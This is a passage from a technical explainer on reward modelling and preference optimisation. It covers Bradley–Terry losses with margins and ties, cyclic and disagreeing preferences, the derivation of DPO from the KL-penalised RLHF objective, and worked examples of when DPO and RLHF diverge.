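In Lambert's illustration, a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 have a margin of 3. If the model currently scores the chosen response 1.5 higher, the gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.18 under the plain loss and 0.82 with the margin. With the margin, the magnitude falls to 0.18 only when the gap reaches 4.5. It never reaches zero, so the margin sets no upper limit on the scores. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements with scale. Lambert says that none of the popular modifications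 of the loss has become standard.

Margins based on ratings bring back the problem that comparisons were meant to avoid, since two people who agree on the better answer may still rate it differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking for another comparison instead. The labeler looks at two preference pairs and decides in which of them the preference is stronger. If $\Delta_s$ is the score gap in the pair with the stronger preference and $\Delta_w$ the gap in the other, the loss is

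$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta_s - \mathrm{sg}[\Delta_w]\big)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat $\Delta_w$ as a fixed number. The weaker pair's current gap thus serves as the margin for the stronger pair. Without the stop, training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, which would make $\Delta_w$ negative.

Chittepu and colleagues tested this in a version of DPO rather than on a separate reward model, and they derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one variant picked the preferred response in held-out pairs about 8 percentage points more often than the nearest baseline. It even beat a version that used the actual rating differences as margins. But it improved on weak preferences and did worse on strong ones, which the researchers found can lower the quality of the text the model writes.

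### Plain-loss reward models in current use

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. People verified a small part of the data with search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more of it, using the verified pairs as examples, and reward models helped filter the rest.

The best-known test for reward models is RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. The team's 8-billion-parameter model, based on Llama, scored 96.4 per cent on it. The model also scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, which requires picking the best of several responses, and averaged about 86 over seven benchmarks. An earlier Skywork reward model on a Llama base of the same size averaged 69.1. The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, came within a point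 of the older 27-billion-parameter model. Based on its experiments, the team attributes the improvement to both the amount of data and the care in selecting it.

RewardBench scores alone are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues found that raising a model's score from about 80 to above 90 often brought no improvement on other benchmarks, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known data contamination. The wider set of tests is more convincing. Liu and colleagues also compared reward models built on Gemma-2-27B and found that every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original with the plain loss, though they don't claim this holds for other model families.

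*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the pairwise loss with rating prediction on a dataset that had both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Across many base models, those trained to predict the ratings did much better than those trained on the preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. The rating models had a data advantage, because the preference version left out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart. Earlier work on models of about 70 billion parameters had also found the two methods similar. Still, a developer who already has careful ratings may get a weaker scoring model by converting them into preferences.

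### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so it can't represent a tie, where a labeler finds two responses equally good. Many developers discard such pairs. Christiano and colleagues kept them in the training data by setting the target probability to 0.5, but the model still can't predict how often ties will occur.

Statisticians solved this problem long ago. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 assumes that a judge can't perceive a difference below some threshold and declares a tie instead. For strengths $p_i$ and $p_j$,

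$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \nu p_j} = \sigma(s_i - s_j - \ln \nu)$$

with $\nu \ge 1$, and ties take up the probability that the two possible wins leave over. The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry formula with a constant margin of $\ln \nu$, so a developer who adds the same margin to every pair is fitting the winning half of this model without the ties.

Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

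$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j + 2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j + 2\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set $\nu$ to 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and to 1 in Davidson's, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With strengths of 3 and 1, the models then predict:

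| Outcome | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger item wins | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Tie | none | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Weaker item wins | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Davidson's model keeps the odds of one item winning rather than the other at 3 to 1, as Luce's axiom requires, while the Rao–Kupper model raises them to 5 to 1.

### Cyclic preferences and disagreement

When preferences form a cycle, the fitted ranking depends on which pairs labelers compare. In the previous section's cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each three times in four. The fitted scores are equal only if labelers compare all three pairs equally often. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the best fit ranks A first and C last, and predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten, although C actually wins three times in four. If they compare only B with C and C with A, the best fit ranks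 B first.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever no set of Bradley–Terry scores matches the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how the responses were sampled. This is awkward for RLHF because the policy's responses change during training, so the scores that best fit its early output may not best fit its later output. The paper's alternative is a model that takes both responses as input and directly predicts the probability that one is preferred to the other, without scoring each response separately. Training then aims for a policy whose responses people prefer, on average, to those of any competing policy.

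Disagreement between people is a different problem, because each person's preferences may be consistent. If 60 per cent of labelers always prefer the brisk answer for the panicking presenter and 40 per cent always prefer the warm one, the best-fitting model scores the brisk answer 0.41 points higher. The gap would be the same if every labeler wavered, choosing the brisk answer 60 per cent of the time. In both cases, a policy that only maximizes the score will give everyone the brisk answer.

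*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each user's choices, which preserves the differences between users but requires enough choices from each one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* keeps one model and has it predict a probability for each possible rating of a response. The probability that one response beats another is then the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. Suppose half the labelers would rate the warm answer 9 and half would rate it 2, while everyone would rate the brisk one 5. Each answer wins half the time, so their Bradley–Terry scores would be equal, as they would be for two identical answers. The predicted ratings would have two peaks for the warm answer and one for the brisk one.

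A single score also merges different qualities of a response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a safe but unhelpful answer, and suggests separate output layers for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Someone still has to decide how to weigh these scores when they conflict.

### Scores that keep growing

When one candidate wins every comparison, a penalty on the size of the scores keeps the fitted gap finite. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses such a penalty to rank software agents' attempts at the same programming task, and re-centres the scores after every round of fitting. For a single comparison, with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared scores, the best gap is about 1.63 instead of infinity. Unlike the penalty in *Helping or Herding?*, this one shrinks the gap between scores as well as fixing their overall level. The size of the gap therefore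 depends on the arbitrary choice of 0.1 as well as on the data.

Large score differences are also hard to estimate. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) derives a bound in which the error in the score difference is the error in the predicted probability $p$ divided by $p(1-p)$. An error of 0.01 in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the score difference when $p$ is 0.5, but about 0.5 when $p$ is 0.98.

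### Whether the order of scores is enough

Sun and colleagues (ICLR 2025) also ask whether a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry formula at all. If the model is used only to pick the best of several responses, its predicted probabilities can be wrong as long as it puts the responses in the right order. This is because squaring positive scores, or applying any other increasing function, leaves the same response at the top.

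They propose to break up the pairs. Each chosen response becomes an example with the label "won" and each rejected response an example with the label "lost", and an ordinary classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The score is the classifier's log-odds that a response won, so with a neural network the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

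A classifier that labels both responses correctly also orders the pair correctly, so reducing classification errors limits ordering errors. Unlike the pairwise loss, the classification loss depends on the level of the scores as well as their difference. Scores of 3.5 and 2 give a classification loss of 2.16, and scores of 0.75 and −0.75 give 0.77, while the pairwise loss is 0.20 for both. A drawback of classification is that a response's label depends on what it was compared with. A good response is labeled a loser if it was compared with a better one, and the classifier isn't shown the better response alongside it.

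The researchers compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets. They used an existing reward model to simulate a human labeler and added errors to its labels, more often when responses were similar in quality. To test each trained model, they used it to select one of 500 responses, then scored that response with the existing reward model. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The tested error rates ranged from 5 to 38 per cent, which the researchers consider realistic for human labelers.

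They also found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar. Such comparisons would connect the separate parts of the comparison graph from the previous section. But the simulated labeler could score any response on a single scale, whereas a person might find it hard to say whether advice for a nervous presenter is better than a pasta recipe.

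The argument from order works for picking the best response, but is weaker for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, where the sizes of the scores matter. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. Changing the scores while keeping their order can also change which policy has the higher average. For example, if one policy always scores 1 and another scores 0 or 3 with equal probability, the second has the higher average, but if the 3 becomes 1.5, the first does. Liu and colleagues also used the predicted probabilities to build their dataset, looking for more examples like the pairs that their reward model predicted incorrectly or with low confidence.

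### The same assumptions in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it puts its implicit rewards through the same sigmoid, so it inherits the Bradley–Terry assumptions about how people choose. It has no outcome for a tie, can't represent cyclic preferences, and fits the pooled choices of people who disagree. Developers work around ties as they do for reward models. Chen and colleagues report that Meta discarded pairs with similar responses when it applied DPO to Llama 3.

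Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping such pairs in the training data. For translation, they had a model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly better one marked as chosen. Ordinary DPO produced worse translations when trained on both kinds of pair than on the clear pairs alone, and the same happened with summaries. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula inside DPO with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula and labelled the ties as ties, the drop in quality disappeared. This substitution is possible because DPO's log-ratio comes from the KL-penalised objective and does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model.

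## How DPO turns a KL-constrained objective into a pairwise loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the objective that RLHF maximises in its third stage. They solved that objective for the best policy, rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, and substituted that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula.

### The objective as a distance to a target

The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence to the reference policy. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so for a single prompt $x$ both terms fit inside one average:

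$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The plus sign comes from turning the fraction in the KL divergence upside down. Here $r$ can be any reward function and $\pi$ any probability distribution over responses, whether or not a real network could produce it. Dividing by $\beta$ and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ gives a single logarithm:

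$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Apart from its sign, this is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the numerator, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes as the reference reweighted by reward. Each response has its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, a factor that grows with its reward. But these products don't add up to 1, so they aren't a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their sum, which is called the partition function, makes them one:

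$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Replacing the numerator with $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative. Since $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$,

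$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi} \le \sum_y \pi \left( \frac{\pi^*}{\pi} - 1 \right) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

with equality only when the two distributions are identical. This result is known as Gibbs' inequality. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$ itself, and the highest value that the objective can reach is $\beta \log Z(x)$. The solution is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work.

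### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and that $\beta = 1$. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it produces A, the worst response, most often.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
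| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Sum | 1 | | 2.793 | 1 | |

The partition function is 2.793, and dividing the fourth column by it gives the fifth. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a KL divergence of 0.323 from the reference, so its objective is 1.027, which is $\ln 2.793$. The reference policy has no KL penalty, but its average reward is only 0.7, so its objective is also 0.7. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\ln 5 \approx 1.609$, for an objective of 0.391.

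A larger $\beta$ keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal probability of C is 0.80. At $\beta = 5$, it is only 0.26, and A remains the most likely response at 0.43.

With real text, nobody can compute $Z(x)$ this way. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ different responses of 200 tokens, and the sum includes all of them. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula for the optimum hard to use directly.

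### From the policy back to the reward

Dividing the formula for $\pi^*$ by the reference probability, taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The left side is the implicit reward of the optimal policy, shown in the last column of the table. Adding $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is constant for each prompt, gives the original reward. DPO uses this change of variables. In the example, the constant is $\ln 2.793 \approx 1.027$, and adding it to the implicit rewards gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

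The constant is still unknown for real text, but the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on a difference between two rewards:

$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = \left[ \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) \right] - \left[ \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) \right]$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so both brackets contain the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. The probability that a labeler prefers $y_c$ is then

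$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

For C against B in the example, the difference is $0.973 - (-0.027) = 1$ and the probability is 0.73, the same as with the original rewards. The same result follows from odds. The optimal policy makes C 1.81 times as likely as B, while the reference makes it 0.67 times as likely. The first number is $e$ times the second, so the odds that a labeler prefers C to B are $e$ to 1, which is a probability of 0.73.

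The optimal policy in the formula is unknown, so Rafailov and colleagues replace it with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and fit $\theta$ to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the negative average log-likelihood, $-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\big]$, where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of $\pi_\theta$.

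Suppose labelers compare A, B and C an unlimited number of times, choosing according to the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards have the same differences as the true rewards, with B one point above A and C one point above B. Then B must be $0.6e \approx 1.63$ times as likely as A, and C 1.81 times as likely as B. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the policy must be (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). DPO reaches the optimum of the RLHF objective without calculating $Z(x)$ or sampling any text.

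According to Lambert in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, people often overlook that DPO still fits a reward model and that the network it trains is that reward model's optimal policy.

$Z(x)$ cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts improved their reward models, but in DPO such a comparison would leave $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ inside the sigmoid. $Z(x)$ also cancels for rankings of several responses to one prompt, as in the version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues derive from the Plackett–Luce model.

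### One reward in each class

Adding a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to the reward changes neither the pairwise loss nor the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective. The policy stays the same because every $e^{r/\beta}$ is multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and so is $Z(x)$. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (100, 101, 102) therefore belong to the same class, with the same predicted choices and the same optimal policy.

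Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such class contains exactly one implicit reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is a probability distribution. The result assumes a fixed $\beta > 0$ and a fixed reference policy that gives every response a positive probability.

To find this reward, take any member of the class and subtract its own $\beta \log Z(x)$. By the change of variables, the remainder is the log-ratio of the optimal policy. To see that there is only one, suppose that two members of the class have this form, with policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and differ by $f(x)$. Then

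$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$$

for every response. Both sides must add up to 1 over all responses, so $e^{f(x)/\beta} = 1$ and $f(x) = 0$.

In the example, (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) is the only reward in its class whose partition function is 1. With an unrestricted policy, then, writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't limit which preferences DPO can represent, because for any Bradley–Terry reward, some policy has implicit rewards that predict the same choices.

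The theorem also explains how DPO sets the level of the scores, which the pairwise loss does not determine for a separate reward model. The average implicit reward under the reference policy is −0.33 in the example, and by Gibbs' inequality it can never be positive.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward doesn't change the optimum, but leaving it in can make gradient estimates noisy and training unstable. Some earlier projects used the reward of a human-written answer as a rough substitute for this term, but DPO doesn't need such a baseline.

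### What the equivalence assumes

With unlimited data and exact minimisation, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if three conditions hold. The first is that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model for some reward. If they don't, the derivation starts from the wrong choice probabilities. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that under a misspecification of size $\gamma$, DPO has an error proportional to $\gamma$, while RLHF's is proportional only to $\gamma^2$. But it assumes much of this conclusion by assuming that the reward model can represent a reward within order $\gamma^2$ of the true one.

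The second condition is that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. If it gave a response zero probability, the optimal policy would too, however high the reward, and the response's log-ratio would be undefined. Language models satisfy this condition in principle, because they compute token probabilities by exponentiating and normalising, which never gives exactly zero.

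The third condition is that the network can represent the optimal policy. The derivation optimizes over the set of all possible probability distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls this set tabular, because it amounts to a table with a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so changing a parameter to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

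### A disputed further condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs something more: the RLHF optimum must itself give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Call the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one the policy gap when the policy supplies the probabilities, and the reference gap when the reference does. From the change of variables, the policy gap at the optimum is

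$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)}{\beta}$$

If the reference strongly favours the rejected response and $\beta$ is large, this gap can be negative, as in the three-response example at $\beta = 5$. Labelers prefer C to A 88 per cent of the time, but the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.26 and A 0.43. The reference gap is −0.92 and the reward difference adds only $2/5 = 0.4$, so the policy gap is −0.52.

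The substitution that leads to DPO is an algebraic identity, which holds whatever the sign of the policy gap, although Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in such cases. Here the policy gap exceeds the reference gap by 0.4, multiplying by $\beta$ gives 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, which matches the labelers' rate of choosing C. Given unlimited choices of this kind, DPO would settle on the same policy as RLHF, and both would rank A above C because the KL penalty is so strong. Yang and colleagues themselves describe RLHF's result here as the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty.

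So their condition determines whether the optimum ranks responses as people do, rather than whether the two methods agree. Knowing this can keep a developer from taking a low DPO loss as proof that the model now assigns higher probability to the chosen responses than to the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues add a reward for a larger policy gap to the RLHF objective, which leads to a DPO loss with an extra margin. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training with this loss beat ordinary DPO on two chat benchmarks.

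### When the policy class is too small

The failure of the third condition does separate the two methods, and a policy with a single adjustable number is enough to show it. Suppose that a prompt has three responses, D, E and F, that the reference makes them equally likely, and that the trainable policy gives them probabilities proportional to

$$e^{\theta}, \quad e^{-\theta}, \quad 1$$

Raising $\theta$ makes D more likely and E less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards of D, E and F are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, so F's implicit reward is always halfway between the other two.

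*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy class of this kind to show that DPO can miss the best available policy. D and E each have a reward of 1, and F has a reward of 0. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and an accurate reward model, RLHF puts almost all the probability on D or almost all on E. This raises its KL-penalised objective to 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the reference policy.

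DPO leaves the policy at the reference. Raising $\theta$ raises D's implicit reward above F's, which is correct, but lowers E's below F's by the same amount. Labelers are also equally likely to prefer D or E, which favours equal scores. The loss is therefore lowest at $\theta = 0$, whatever the value of $\beta$ and however much better D and E are than F. RLHF can let E become unlikely because its objective is an average over the responses the policy produces, while the DPO loss covers all the pairs in the data, including those with E.

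This example is unusually symmetric. Gopalan and colleagues give a more general account, in which DPO looks for the closest available approximation to the true reward. With unlimited data, the pairwise loss equals a constant plus a sum of KL divergences between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The implicit reward that DPO finds is therefore

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \sum_{x, y, y'} n_{x, y, y'} \, D_{\text{KL}}\big( P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\hat r}(y \succ y' \mid x) \big)$$

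where $r^*$ is the true reward, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy can represent, and $n_{x, y, y'}$ is the number of times labelers compared $y$ with $y'$. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains a reward with the same differences as $r^*$, every divergence can be zero and the counts don't matter, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. If it doesn't, the counts decide which errors the fit accepts. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of models it can choose from.

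To show how bad the result can be, Gopalan and colleagues use the same one-parameter policy with rewards of 2 for D, 3 for E and 1 for F. At $\beta = 1$, different mixtures of comparisons lead to these policies:

| Policy | D | E | F | Average reward | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs D and F | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
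| DPO, almost all pairs D and E | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, almost all pairs E and F | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

When almost all comparisons are between D and F, DPO learns correctly that D is better than F. But this policy can only favor D over F by raising $\theta$, which cuts the probability of E, the best response, from 0.33 to 0.09. As a result, the average reward falls below that of the untrained model. When almost all comparisons are between E and F, DPO moves in the right direction but too far. Its reward is higher than RLHF's, but its larger KL penalty outweighs the gain.

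More labels would not help, because the example already assumes an unlimited number. A better optimiser or a reference that covers the responses more evenly would not help either. Two-stage RLHF can't lower the average reward in this way if its reward model is accurate. The reference is one of the policies available to it and incurs no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the objective must earn at least as much reward. In practice, though, a reward model trained almost entirely on comparisons of D with F would also have little information about E.

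Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of every response in the training data:

$$-\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x, y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_r) + \delta_c - \delta_r \big)$$

Without a restriction, these numbers could fit all the choices by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty therefore limits them to reward changes that would not alter the RLHF solution, as calculated for a policy close to the reference. In the example, D and E must have the same $\delta$. The auxiliary numbers can then account for F's distance from the other two, so only the comparison between D and E determines $\theta$. AuxDPO arrives at the policy in the third row of the table, whichever pair dominates the data. At $\beta = 1$ this policy is close to the RLHF solution but not equal to it, because the method is accurate only when $\beta$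 is large enough to keep the policy near the reference.

Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. AuxDPO ranked held-out pairs better than DPO in all the tests they report on these models.

### When the reward class is too small

A separate reward model can have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues reverse their example by leaving the policy unrestricted and limiting the reward model instead, so that F's score is always halfway between D's and E's. The best fit then gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO finds the true optimum.

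Their results for unlimited data, measured by the KL-penalised objective with the true reward, are:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | Equal if both can represent the same rewards, otherwise either can win |

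The last row follows because DPO's policy is the best one for its implicit reward, and RLHF's is the best available one for its learned reward. If both methods search the same set of rewards and fit the same choices, they find the same reward and so the same policy.

When the sets differ, even a policy trained on a worse reward model can outscore DPO by luck. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the reward model can produce only one reward function, which wrongly scores D above F and F above E, although D and E are equally good. The resulting policy favours D and scores 0.73 on the objective, while DPO stays at the reference policy and scores 0.67. This proves that no general ranking of the two methods exists, but it is little evidence of which would do better on a real task.

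Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which draws new pairs from the policy as it trains and has them labelled. When RLHF and standard DPO are restricted to the same inadequate set of rewards, online DPO can do better than either, because it concentrates the fit on responses the policy currently produces. It can't always make up for a policy class that is too small, and in one of their examples with an accurate reward model, RLHF still does better.

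It is unclear which case applies to real systems. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is the likelier bottleneck, because it has to represent something more complicated than the reward. But for InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of only 6 billion, which might make the reward model the likelier bottleneck.

### Learning from limited data

The complication is that a policy generates one token at a time, so it has to choose the first token before the rest of the response exists, whereas a reward model scores the whole response. Suppose a certain first token adds nothing to the reward, and the reference then continues with a token worth 0 or 2, each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the first token's reference probability by $\tfrac{1}{2}e^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 \approx 4.19$, before normalising. The policy therefore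 has to learn a value for the first token that depends on how the reference would continue, even though a reward model can learn that the token itself is worth 0.

Shi and colleagues use two-token responses to turn this into a result about sample size. The first token has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect its reward, so reward-model training can search for a solution that uses few features. But the best policy's values for the first token also depend on the possible second tokens, and that dependence can involve all $d$ features. To isolate this difference, the researchers give both methods the correct parameters for the second token.

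With $n$ comparisons, the error in DPO's estimated score differences is then at least of order $d/n$. A reward model can reach an error of order $k \log d / n$ by searching for the best set of $k$ features, but this search is impractical when $d$ is large. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights is practical and guarantees an error of at most order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$.

If 10 of 10,000 features matter and there are 100,000 comparisons, then, ignoring constant factors, DPO's error is at least 0.1, the practical reward estimator's is at most 0.03, and the exhaustive search's is at most 0.001. The practical estimator's square-root bound shrinks more slowly than DPO's $d/n$ as data accumulate, so its guarantee is better only while $n$ is below about $d^2 / (k \log d)$, or 1.1 million comparisons here. With more data than that, only the exhaustive search has a proven advantage over DPO.

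Shi and colleagues suggest that real rewards are often simple in this way, which would help explain why two-stage RLHF has beaten DPO in some experiments. Their tests with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) are consistent with this, since the reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward appeared as the number of training pairs fell. But the proof relies on an estimator that explicitly favours rewards with few features, and the plain pairwise loss has no term that does this.

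## What the fixed reference policy does inside the DPO loss

In the derivation of DPO, the reference policy is a probability distribution over every possible response. In the loss, it comes down to one number per preference pair. The difference between the two implicit rewards contains four log-probabilities, and grouping them by model instead of by response shows this:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_r) = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

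The first logarithm on the right is the policy gap, $\Delta_\theta$, and the second is the reference gap, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. The loss for one pair is therefore

$$-\log \sigma\big( \beta (\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}) \big)$$

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss in this form. In outline:

```
policy_gap    = policy_logp_chosen - policy_logp_rejected
reference_gap = ref_logp_chosen - ref_logp_rejected     # constant
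loss = -log_sigmoid(beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap))
```

The reference is frozen, so a pair's reference gap stays the same throughout training. The loss subtracts this gap from the policy's own gap, so it depends only on how much the policy has improved on the reference for that pair.

Training usually starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference. The two gaps are then equal, the sigmoid gives 0.5, and every pair has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, however well the model ranks it. If the first loss in a training log is far from 0.693, either the developer chose a different model as the reference or the code has a bug.

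### The gradient

Let $u = \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, as it was for the scores of a reward model. The reference gap contains no trainable parameters, so the gradient of $u$ is $\beta$ times the gradient of the policy gap alone. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\theta)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \, \nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

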